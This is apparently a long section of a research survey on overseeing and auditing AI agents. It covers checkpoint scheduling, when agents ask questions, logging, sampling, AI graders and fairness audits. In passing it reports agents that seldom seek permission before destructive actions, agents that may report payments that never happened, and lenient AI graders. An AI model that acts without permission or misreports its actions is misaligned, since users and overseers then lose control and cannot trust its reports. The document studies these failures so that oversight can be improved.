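A threshold is hard to set if people disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan reports moderate agreement among three AI personas, with a kappa of 0.52, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The personas were language models told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one 45, roughly in line with their instructions. The kappa is therefore weak evidence of how much people disagree.

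For *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer science students judged 156 short scenarios in which an agent could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on 79 scenarios, and they split two to one on 70. On the simpler question of whether the agent should go ahead, their agreement was 0.54 on a similar scale.

More detailed instructions may help annotators agree. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a set of tests for agents in risky situations, three annotators rated each action with full written definitions in front of them. They were unanimous about the safety of 70 out of 84 actions. But the researchers also dropped eight samples that were unclear or had more than one defensible label, and the actions differed from those in the other studies, so the definitions may not fully explain the agreement.

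People seem to agree even less about when to interrupt an agent. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) had three people mark where someone should step in during a 56-action debugging run. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action appeared on all three lists. Their agreement was 0.047, barely better than chance. This was a single run, but it suggests that a company can't treat one expert's judgement as the correct answer.

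A threshold always reflects somebody's tolerance for risk. If a claims department manager keeps the default, the software's builder has chosen that tolerance for them.

### Where to put the checks in a long task

Turan's model treats actions as a queue of separate requests, but in a long task, one mistake can make every later step wrong. An agent that picks the wrong arrival date for a trip may then book the hotel and taxi for the wrong dates.

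In *When Should Users Check?* (2026), Zhou, Roy and colleagues studied where to place checks in such tasks. They first watched eight people use existing agents for jobs such as planning trips and editing images. In one case, the agent's list of actions recorded a click on July 4th while the screenshot showed July 9th. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check the work.

Most participants followed the same cycle. They checked whether the result was right. If it wasn't, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then told the agent how to correct it, and the agent redid the work from that step onwards.

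A check takes time even when nothing is wrong, but delaying it can mean a longer search for the error and more work to redo. The model by Zhou and colleagues accounts for both, using the agent's chance of getting each step right and the time needed to confirm, diagnose and redo it. It starts from the final step, which always gets a check, and works backwards to find the schedule with the lowest expected time. After an error, it can calculate a new schedule for the remaining steps.

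Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent has a 10% chance of getting each one wrong. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Each check takes the user 10 seconds, finding an error takes the user 3 seconds per step, and redoing work takes the agent 10 seconds per step. If the agent goes wrong at step two and nobody checks until the end, the user spends 6 seconds finding the error and the agent spends 90 seconds redoing steps two to ten. With a check after step four, the agent redoes only steps two to four, which takes 30 seconds.

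The expected times below weight each possible error by its probability. They exclude the first run and the time spent typing corrections, which average the same under every schedule.

| When the user checks | Expected time for checking and redoing |
|---|---|
| After every step | 126 seconds |
| Only at the end | 96 seconds |
| After steps four, seven and ten | 71 seconds |

The third schedule is the fastest possible for these numbers. More reliable agents need fewer checks. In a 16-step simulation, Zhou and colleagues found that the best schedule checked nearly every step when the agent got at most 70% of steps right, but checked only once, at the end, when it got 99% right. Anthropic reports a similar trend in real use, with Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks from the company's staff doubling between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions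 per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedules on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them.

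Intermediate checks cut time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but they added 4.5% when the error came late. Every trial in this comparison contained an error, but at the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, about a third of such tasks would contain none. The extra checks would only slow people down on those tasks, so the average saving in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

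The model also assumes that a user who checks will recognise a wrong result. In the earlier study of eight people, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. A missed error does extra damage under this method because the model treats every step before a passed check as correct. If the user misses the wrong date at step four, the search at step seven will start from step five.

A more serious limitation is that the model minimises time, not harm. It counts an email sent to the wrong client only as the time needed to find the mistake and resend the email. If the agent were 99% reliable, the fastest schedule could leave the only check until after the email had gone. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and suggest that future versions account for more than time and require checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

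### Fixed checkpoints, risk thresholds and questions from the agent

The simplest way to include mandatory checks is to fix them in advance. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose writing them into an application's specification, so that work pauses at those points for a person's permission or advice. An insurer could require a pause before every payment, and an auditor could later confirm that each pause happened. But the same pause applies to a routine $200 claim and a suspicious $48,000 one, and fixed checks do nothing about a mistake that nobody anticipated.

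A risk threshold can let the $200 claim through and stop the larger one, but it depends on a good score. Modgil tested a monitor that estimated an agent's "frustration" from its difficulties and raised an alarm when the estimate passed a threshold. Across five runs, each of its three alarms went off on between 39% and 83% of actions. Modgil acknowledged in a later correction that the monitor had no way to register that the agent had recovered, so the estimate only went up. That was a flaw in this monitor's design, but any score that accumulates over a run needs a way to come down.

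An agent that asks when it is unsure can raise problems that neither a checklist nor a score would cover. For example, it might find two files called final_report.pdf and ask which one the user means. This takes little of the user's attention if the agent asks only when it needs to. But the agent won't ask about a request it has confidently misread, so its questions can't replace a fixed check before a payment.

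### Whether agents ask at the right moments

Asking a person is usually most useful before the agent has built on a wrong guess. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this benefit declines by removing information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplying it at different points in the run. They counted a task as a success if the agent completed it in at least one of three attempts.

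In one set of short tasks with online tools, agents that never received a missing detail about the goal succeeded 40% of the time. Supplying the detail a tenth of the way through the task raised the success rate to 78%. Supplying it 30% of the way through raised the rate only to 50%, and after the 70% point it no longer helped. Details about inputs, such as which data source to use, lost their value more slowly.

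The steep decline for goals is based on only 18 combinations of task and model. In a set of software tasks, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. Asking early is sensible, but a late question can still be worth the interruption.

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which three models could ask questions whenever they chose. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. An agent with the wrong goal that waited this long to ask would already have done much of the work.

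Newer models are much better at finding out what they need to know. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five missing, ambiguous or contradictory details that the agent can resolve only by asking. Its Ask-F1 score combines the share of these details that the agent asks about with the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four out of five details scores only 14.5%, because 46 of its questions were irrelevant.

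In April 2026, the models tested completed 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. By early December, the two leading models scored 80 and 77 in the test's public ranking, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. These scores are apparently percentages of tasks completed. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in April with 24%, scores 38 in the current ranking, so the old and new figures may not be directly comparable. The leaders still score about twice as high as it does.

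Part of this improvement may come from training. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model got better at asking questions and completing tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming. Instructions can help too, but less predictably. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) found that customised instructions and an extra tool for asking questions raised the completion rate from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code.

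These tests concern missing information, but an agent that knows exactly which file the user means may still need permission to delete it. Pochampally compared how ten models judged proposed actions with what they did when carrying out the same tasks with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when doing the work. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

*CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) tested nine models on conversations that involved destructive actions. The model that sought permission most often did so for 53 of 1,402 destructive calls, or 3.8%. Most of the questions the models asked were meant to clarify the request, so an agent can ask many sensible questions and still delete a file without permission.

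Written rules can close much of this gap. When Pochampally stated explicitly when to act and when to ask, the three models tested followed the rules with 97–100% accuracy. A user who wants to approve every permanent deletion should therefore write that rule down instead of relying on the agent's judgement. Enforcing the rule with a permission prompt is safer still.

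## Auditing an agent's decisions for accuracy

Wherever a company places its checkpoints, an agent will carry out most of its actions without human review. An accuracy audit estimates afterwards how many of its decisions were wrong. The insurer whose agent paid $48,000 for $4,800 of water damage knows about that mistake, but not whether the agent makes one like it in every 20 claims or every 20,000. The insurer should base its decision to keep using the agent on that error rate.

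To measure how accurate an agent's decisions are, an auditor defines the decision being audited and the standard for judging it, secures the records, draws and grades a sample, and estimates the error rate. The auditor then traces the causes of the errors and repeats the audit whenever the agent changes.

### The decision and the standard

Auditors have to settle what counts as one decision before they see any results. Suppose an agent handles 400 claims with 25 tool calls each, and 20 of the claims are paid incorrectly because of one faulty call each. The error rate is 5% of claims but only 0.2% of tool calls. A vendor might prefer to advertise the 0.2%, but customers care whether their claims are paid correctly, which the 5% measures.

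Auditors might count a payment as correct if it is within $100 of what an experienced assessor would approve. They should also record the size of each error, since otherwise an overpayment of $43,200 would count the same as one of $101.

Auditors whose standard covers only the result can pass work that no expert would accept. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, for example, the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. If that fly had been less typical, the answer would have been wrong, but the file would have looked just as tidy.

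A sound method can still give wrong labels if the data are misaligned, as with the misnumbered video frames in the laboratory's leg-movement task. The agent must convert positions into speeds, smooth them, and label the leg as swinging whenever its speed exceeds a cutoff. These labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so the agent must also match the speeds to a separate file that records when the fly walked. An auditor could catch a mismatch by comparing a few labels with the original video.

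A standard for methods should still allow more than one method. The laboratory's lead researcher accepted that a trained classifier might be as valid as a speed cutoff for separating swinging from standing.

The insurer could therefore grade the agent's decision on each claim twice, once for the amount and once for how the agent reached it. An agent might pay the correct $4,800 because it copied the figure from the customer's form without opening the repair estimate. That agent would also pay the inflated amount to the next customer who inflates a claim.

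### What the records must hold

An auditor can reconstruct a decision only if someone kept the evidence. For the $48,000 payment, the log would need to contain the following.

| What the log holds | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and instructions | Whether the agent that made the payment is the one now running |
| Inputs, with their sources and times | Whether the estimate the agent received said $4,800 |
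| Every tool call, with its exact details and result | Where the figure changed and who received the money |
| Permissions and rules in force | Whether a payment ceiling applied that day |
| Results of automated checks | Whether a check passed the payment or never ran |
| Human interventions, with the person's name, the time and what they saw | Who approved the payment and whether the estimate was on the screen |

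*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, proposes a similar record for every order, including any human approval or override and the broker's confirmation of the trade. The confirmation matters because an agent may report a payment or trade that never went through. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds the harness version and the scope of the agent's credentials.

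An auditor can use these records to replay a decision, but may get a different answer. Language models choose their words partly at random, and vendors sometimes update a model without notice. If the log doesn't identify the model version and inputs, the auditor can't tell whether the difference comes from chance, a new model or a changed document. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* therefore recommends that auditors replay a sample of decisions and report how often the results match.

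A log that nobody has tampered with can still be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends checking it against a record that the agent doesn't write. The insurer could compare the agent's log with the bank's list of payments, and any payment that appears only on the bank's list would reveal a gap in the log. This is easier if each action has its own ID, as in the system that *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes.

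Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging throughout their lifetime, but *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't specify a log of an agent's session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says developers should build the logging and deployers should configure and protect it. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their records consistent.

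Keeping everything also has drawbacks. A complete log may contain customers' medical or bank details, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that this makes it a valuable target for attackers. It can also be hard to use. Passi and Singh found that the evidence is often scattered across plans, tool calls and the agent's memory, so even a user with access to all of it may not be able to work out why the agent dropped a constraint.

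### Drawing a sample

A random sample gives every decision the same chance of selection. If an auditor checks 400 random claims and finds 20 errors, the estimated error rate is 5%. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error, where p is the estimated rate and n the sample size, is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The margin of error here is about 2.1 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. Halving the margin would take four times as many claims.

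An audit sample can contain no errors even when the agent makes some. If an agent decided 1% of insurance claims wrongly, a random sample of 300 claims would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 claims can therefore rule out error rates much above 1%, but not 1% itself. For an insurer with 100,000 claims a year, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 errors.

Customer complaints help find errors but can't replace a random sample. Someone owed $4,800 will probably call if they receive $480 but may not if they receive $48,000.

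Auditors should also sample the unit they plan to report on. Anthropic acknowledges that its study of nearly a million tool calls overrepresents agents that make many calls in a row, because each call had its own chance of selection. An insurer that sampled tool calls would overrepresent its longest claims in the same way. A sample of 400 calls from 20 claims also provides less information than one of 400 calls from 400 claims, because one early mistake can make every later call in a claim wrong.

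Rare, high-stakes actions need a separate sample. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about eight. Even if all eight were correct, the error rate for irreversible actions could be as high as 31%. A random sample would need about 37,500 actions to include 300 irreversible ones. A company can instead list all the irreversible actions in its log and draw 300 from the list.

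The auditor must then weight the two samples by their share of all actions to get an overall error rate. Suppose 30 of the 300 irreversible actions sampled were wrong (10%), along with 20 of the 400 other actions (5%). Irreversible actions make up only 0.8% of the total, so the overall rate is just over 5%. Combining the samples without weighting would give 50 errors in 700, or 7.1%, which is too high. The insurer should report the 10% separately, because it barely affects the overall rate.

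### AI models as graders

Grading 700 actions by hand takes a long time, so companies often have a second AI model grade the traces. The best of these graders are now about as reliable as people at judging whether an agent completed a simple task. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), graduate students marked 931 runs by smartphone agents as successes or failures. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences, and the best AI grader matched their final verdicts 90.9% of the time.

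Nearly half of those runs were failures, so the 90.9% doesn't show how well the grader would do where errors are rare. In the hardest cases, one grader model tended to reject successful runs and another tended to accept failed ones. A company that switches graders could therefore see the agent's measured error rate change even if the agent stays the same.

Questions about the process are harder for AI graders. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, collected more than 67,000 human labels on the steps agents took in desktop computer tasks. They scored graders out of 100 for agreement with these labels:

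| What the grader judged at each step | People | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent completed a subgoal | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Whether it made progress | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Whether the subgoal was possible at all | 91.6 | 61.9 |

People also agreed less with one another about progress and feasibility, so part of the gap may reflect real ambiguity. Still, a grader like this might correctly record that an agent had settled a claim but fail to detect that a needed estimate was missing. AI graders can also be lenient. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), the AI grader agreed with human raters on 91.8% of items, and when it disagreed, it most often gave full marks where people gave partial credit.

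Even a grader that is good at finding problems is of little use if its findings lead to no action. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia. The agent's automated quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them.

The AI grader had recorded many problems of this kind, with notes about a suspected bug in 125 of the 220 conversations in one set. But its form had categories only for the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of its 114 notes about carts and order confirmations under tone of voice. One of the conversations filed this way involved a customer who mentioned a dairy allergy just before confirming an order. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so the grader's notes had no effect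 on it.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

An imperfect grader can badly distort an error rate. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions and 500 are wrong, a true error rate of 5%. A grader that catches 80% of errors will flag 400 of these. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 correct decisions, that adds 475 false alarms. The measured error rate is then 8.75%, and more than half of the 875 flagged decisions are correct.

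The auditor can work backwards from the 8.75% with a formula from 1978, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to AI graders:

true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

With these numbers, that is (8.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 5%.

The catch rate and false alarm rate come from a calibration set, which consists of decisions that people have also graded. If the set is small, the corrected rate will be very uncertain. With 100 known errors and 100 correct decisions, Lee and colleagues' method gives an interval from zero to roughly 10% for this example. Having people grade 400 random decisions would give a more precise estimate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, because nearly all decisions are correct. Adding 900 more correct decisions would reduce the margin of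 error to about two percentage points, but people would have to grade more decisions than in the random sample of 400.

An AI grader therefore saves the most effort if the insurer can reuse the calibration. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) checked GPT-5.4 on 164 pairs of peer-review comments, where it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, then reused those rates to correct the model's results on 65,704 pairs. Reusing the calibration assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same, which may stop being true when the insurer starts handling a new type of claim.

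The formula is unreliable when the grader is weak, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. If the grader catches 8% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct decisions, the auditor has to divide by the difference, 0.03, so a one-point error in the share flagged changes the estimated error rate by 33 points. No correction could recover the true error rate for the ordering agent, because its gate flagged nothing.

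Planting errors is a quick way to build a calibration set, but planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested a simple classifier that read one turn of a run at a time. It identified the faulty turn in 65.7% of runs with planted errors but only 20.0% of runs with natural errors. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run up to that point, did slightly better on the natural errors. A calibration set should therefore include some natural errors.

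### When the correct answer is late, disputed or missing

Ground truth, the correct answer or actual outcome, may not be known until long after the decision. A bank that uses an agent to approve two-year loans won't have full repayment figures for two years, and may have replaced the model by then. It can use missed payments in the first three months as an early sign, if these predicted defaults among older loans. It should also compare loans of the same age, since newer loans have had less time to default.

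If experts disagree about the correct answer, as they do about which actions are risky, the auditor can have two people grade each decision independently, then report the error rate as a range. Suppose the graders agree that 16 of 400 decisions were wrong and disagree about another 12. The error rate is then between 4% and 7%, before allowing for sampling error. If most of the disputed cases involve the same rule, the insurer probably needs to clarify the rule before it can fairly judge the agent.

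Sometimes a decision itself prevents anyone from learning the outcome. A bank learns whether approved applicants repay, but not whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a bank's agent reviews 1,000 loan applications and approves 700, and 35 of those borrowers default. The bank might report an error rate of 5%, but that counts only the approved loans. Across all 1,000 decisions, the error rate could be anywhere from 3.5%, if none of the 300 rejected applicants would have repaid, to 33.5%, if all of them would have. Repayment records alone can't narrow this range because they don't cover rejected applicants.

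The bank could estimate the missing outcomes from approved applicants with similar records. This fails if the agent rejected people for reasons that aren't in the records, such as something in a letter. If the bank assigns applications to loan officers at random, it can also use the outcomes from the more lenient ones, who approve some people that stricter colleagues would reject.

The most direct solution is to approve a small random share of the applicants the agent would reject. If 40 out of 50 repay, the agent is clearly turning away many good customers. The bank would have to accept some losses, and the method is unacceptable where a wrong approval could injure someone.

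Automated checks on agents create the same problem. When a check blocks a command, nobody learns whether the command would have done harm, so the check's false alarms are hard to count. The remedy is cheaper than it is for loans, because the company can often run the blocked command in an isolated copy of the system and see what happens.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

The insurer can't work out what to fix from an error rate alone. Researchers usually look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In an example from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a group of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12. The decisive error came at step 16, when another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the group answered five instead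 of six.

The steps after an agent's original mistake often look worse than the mistake itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent that clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent the following steps trying to recover. A grader that judges each step separately may identify one of the failed recovery attempts as the original mistake.

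Locating these errors also takes people a long time. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts spent about 84 hours on 184 failures and were unsure about 15–30% of their answers. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%.

By October 2026, Deng and colleagues' method could find the exact step where the error occurred in 52.7% of the same cases. It maps how each step uses information from earlier ones and traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards. Better models explain part of the gain, since one of the 2025 methods reached 37.5% with a 2026 model. The new method also came within three steps of the error in 71.7% of cases, which could spare an auditor from reading most of a long trace.

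It scored even higher, 80.3%, on a newer test with planted errors, but scores on such tests can be misleading. For one of the agent systems in that test, Xu and Gao's simple classifier identified the faulty step in all 311 runs without comparing it with any other step. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found it in 56–59% of runs. Smaller models trained on the test's answers scored almost 100%, apparently because the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error. When the researchers added reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points.

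Many failed runs contain no decisive error. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failed runs by agents serving simulated airline and retail customers. Only 66 contained an action that made success impossible. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have finished the job. By convention, researchers label the point where the agent gave up as the error. That point is usually near the end, so a rule that always picks the last step was right 67–96% of the time without using any of the run's content.

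The cause may also lie outside the agent. Perhaps the insurer's scanning software dropped a decimal point and turned $4,800.0 into $48,000. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends changing one thing at a time, such as the agent, the harness or the environment, to see whether the failure persists. If the evidence fits several causes equally well, the auditor should record the cause as unresolved.

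### Repeating the audit after a change

Suppose the insurer replaces the scanner and finds 12 errors in a new sample of 400, down from 20. The error rate has fallen from 5% to 3%, but the margin of error on that difference is about 2.7 percentage points, so the improvement could be due to chance. Running the old and new versions on the same claims gives a more sensitive comparison. The auditor should also add new claims, in case the fix works only on the claims used to develop it.

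Running each claim several times is also worthwhile. Researchers in Passi and Singh's laboratory distinguished between an agent that can sometimes complete a task and one that does so reliably, and a single successful run can't show which kind an agent is. An insurer that uses a vendor's model should repeat the audit when the vendor updates the model, even if the insurer has changed nothing.

### Which disputes an audit can settle

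Supporters of the approval and exceptions views disagree about whether people or automated checks let fewer errors through, and an audit can measure this. The insurer could randomly assign similar claims to human reviewers or to an automated check, then grade a sample of the actions each allowed. The graders shouldn't know whether a person or the automated check handled a claim. They should also sample the actions each stopped, to count false alarms.

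An audit can also test the organisational view that working conditions cause errors. If the log records each reviewer's workload and what their screen displayed, the insurer can compare the error rates of reviewers who handle 200 claims a day with those of reviewers who handle 50. Random assignment of claims matters here too, because managers may otherwise give the difficult ones to their best reviewers.

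Other disagreements are about values. An audit can't determine whether customers are entitled to a human decision, or how many wrongly rejected customers are as bad as one large overpayment. The insurer has to weigh these two kinds of error against each other before it can call any error rate acceptable.

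## Auditing an agent's decisions for fairness

A fairness audit compares how an agent treats different groups of people, to find patterns that other checks can miss. An accuracy audit might show that a hiring agent wrongly rejects 5% of applicants without showing that most of those wrongly rejected are women. A recruiter who approves every rejection could also miss this, because each rejection may look reasonable and the pattern appears only across hundreds of them.

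The auditor first has to decide what equal treatment means, because an agent can pass one common fairness test and fail another on the same decisions.

### Measures of fairness

The simplest measure of fairness is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. US regulators have used the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb since 1978. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. Other measures also consider whether applicants were qualified, or whether changing only a protected trait would change the decision.

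| Measure | Formula | The agent passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | Group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group | The ratio is at least 0.8 |
| Error rates | Qualified people rejected ÷ all qualified people, and unqualified people accepted ÷ all unqualified people | Both rates are the same in every group |
| Precision | Qualified people accepted ÷ all people accepted | It is the same in every group |
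| Flip rate | Matched pairs with different decisions ÷ all matched pairs | It is no higher than for identical applications |

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs. Group A includes 500 qualified people and Group B includes 300. In both groups, the agent accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people accepted | 400 of 500 | 240 of 300 |
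| Unqualified people accepted | 100 of 500 | 140 of 700 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| Precision | 80% | 63% |

The error rates are equal, so a qualified person has the same chance of being accepted in either group. But the selection-rate ratio is 38 ÷ 50, or 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. Precision also differs, because 37% of the people accepted from Group B are unqualified, compared with 20% of those from Group A.

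The four-fifths rule also has weaknesses. If an insurer's agent pays 98% of one group's claims and 92% of another's, the ratio is 0.94 and the agent passes, yet it rejects the second group's claims four times as often. The rule is also unreliable for small numbers. An agent that accepts five out of ten men and four out of ten women just passes with a ratio of 0.8, but accepting one fewer woman would lower the ratio to 0.6.

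### Why an agent can't pass every test

The conflict between these measures comes from arithmetic, so a better agent wouldn't necessarily remove it. Alexandra Chouldechova showed this in 2017 with a formula that links error rates to precision. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, then:

share of unqualified accepted = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × share of qualified accepted

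For Group B, this gives 0.3/0.7 × 0.37/0.63 × 0.8, or about 20%. If two groups differ in p but have the same precision and the same share of qualified people accepted, the left side of the equation has to differ, so the agent will accept unqualified people from one group more often than from the other.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016. Ideally, a score of 70 would mean the same chance of being qualified in both groups. The average score of qualified people would also be the same in both groups, as would the average score of unqualified people. No score can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal shares of qualified people or the score predicts perfectly.

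Both papers followed a dispute about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The program's maker replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be correct because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates.

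Changing the hiring agent to pass another test would help some people at the expense of others. To give Group B the same 80% precision while still accepting 240 qualified people, the agent could accept only 60 unqualified ones. An unqualified applicant would then have a 9% chance of being accepted in Group B but a 20% chance in Group A. Equal selection rates would require 120 more acceptances from Group B, and since only 60 qualified people remain, at least half of the extra places would go to unqualified applicants. Even an agent that made no mistakes would accept 50% of Group A and 30% of Group B, a ratio of 0.6.

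Someone has to make a value judgement about which of these outcomes is acceptable, and it depends partly on how far they trust the record of who is qualified. If that record consists of managers' ratings, and managers have underrated people from Group B, an agent with equal error rates would reproduce the managers' prejudice. Selection rates don't depend on the ratings, so they are worth checking even when the employer believes the groups differ.

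### Testing with matched applications

Paired testing lets an auditor check for bias without judging who is qualified. The auditor submits two applications that are identical except for a sign of a protected trait, usually the name, and compares the responses.

Economists developed the method to test human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a 2004 study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A 2022 study by Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

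The problem persists among human recruiters. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026), researchers sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 advertisements for new graduates. For management jobs, Black men, Black women, White women and Hispanic men got 18–28% fewer callbacks than otherwise identical White men. The gaps were narrower where employers could rely on verifiable criteria. An audit should therefore compare the agent with the people it would replace as well as with an ideal.

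Paired tests need large samples because most pairs get the same decision and provide no information about the gap. If d is the share of pairs with different decisions and g is the gap between the groups, the number of independent pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap is roughly:

7.84 × d / g²

If the two applications in a pair get different decisions 6% of the time, detecting a gap of two percentage points takes about 1,200 pairs, and detecting a gap of half a point takes about 19,000. Sending that many applications to human employers is a major project, but a language model can process them cheaply.

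A language model may give different answers to the same application, so an auditor also has to submit identical applications repeatedly to measure the random variation. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an auditor could easily mistake chance for bias by comparing the spread across six groups with the difference between two identical runs, because the gap between the highest and lowest of six random scores is, on average, about 2.25 times the difference between two. The researchers had made this mistake in an earlier draft, where they interpreted a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity.

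A paired test also covers only the trait the auditor varies. A name can suggest social class as well as race, and Morla and colleagues confirmed that the names they used suggested both. Age is harder to signal through a name, so an auditor usually has to state it or imply it through dates, which may change other parts of the application.

More importantly, the test can't detect a neutral rule that affects groups differently. An agent that rejects everyone with a two-year gap in employment would treat every matched pair identically. If women have more of these gaps because they more often care for children, the agent could still reject far more women. An employer therefore also needs to check each group's selection rate among real applicants.

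### What audits of language models have found

Gao and colleagues applied the paired method to 14 language models, using 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and four pairs of fictitious candidates per advertisement. Each model decided, "yes" or "no", whether a candidate should get a phone screen. That produced 24,024 pairs per model for race and 48,048 for gender, which 13 of the models completed.

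GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. In 953 pairs it accepted only the White-sounding candidate, and in 443 only the Black-sounding one. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the other twelve models favoured women, one by 5.8 points.

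Gao and colleagues think the reversal came from changes in how companies train models to behave. Their data are consistent with this explanation, but they didn't test it, and the evidence for the older pattern comes from a single model. The newest OpenAI model they tested, GPT-5.4-mini, had no significant race or gender gap.

A small average gap can hide many inconsistent decisions. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.0-point race gap, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15% of the total). By subtraction, about 2,180 of these favoured the Black-sounding name and 1,460 the White-sounding one. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average, but each would have mattered to the applicant. Some may have been unrelated to race, since changing one White-sounding name to another could also change an answer.

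The audit tested a simpler task than most employers would set. The models judged one candidate at a time and answered in a single word, and the GPT-5 models ran with reasoning switched off. Morla and colleagues cite research by Karvonen and Marks, who found that instructions to avoid bias worked in simple tests but stopped working once they added realistic detail. A model that passes with a bare profile may therefore behave differently with a real CV and a company's own hiring instructions.

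AgentFairBench covers lending and medical triage as well as hiring. It presents each fictitious person under six names, one for each combination of three racial groups and two genders. The lending test records whether the model approves a loan and which of five interest-rate tiers it chooses. The tiers can reveal a borrower who gets the loan but pays more for it, which approval rates alone would miss.

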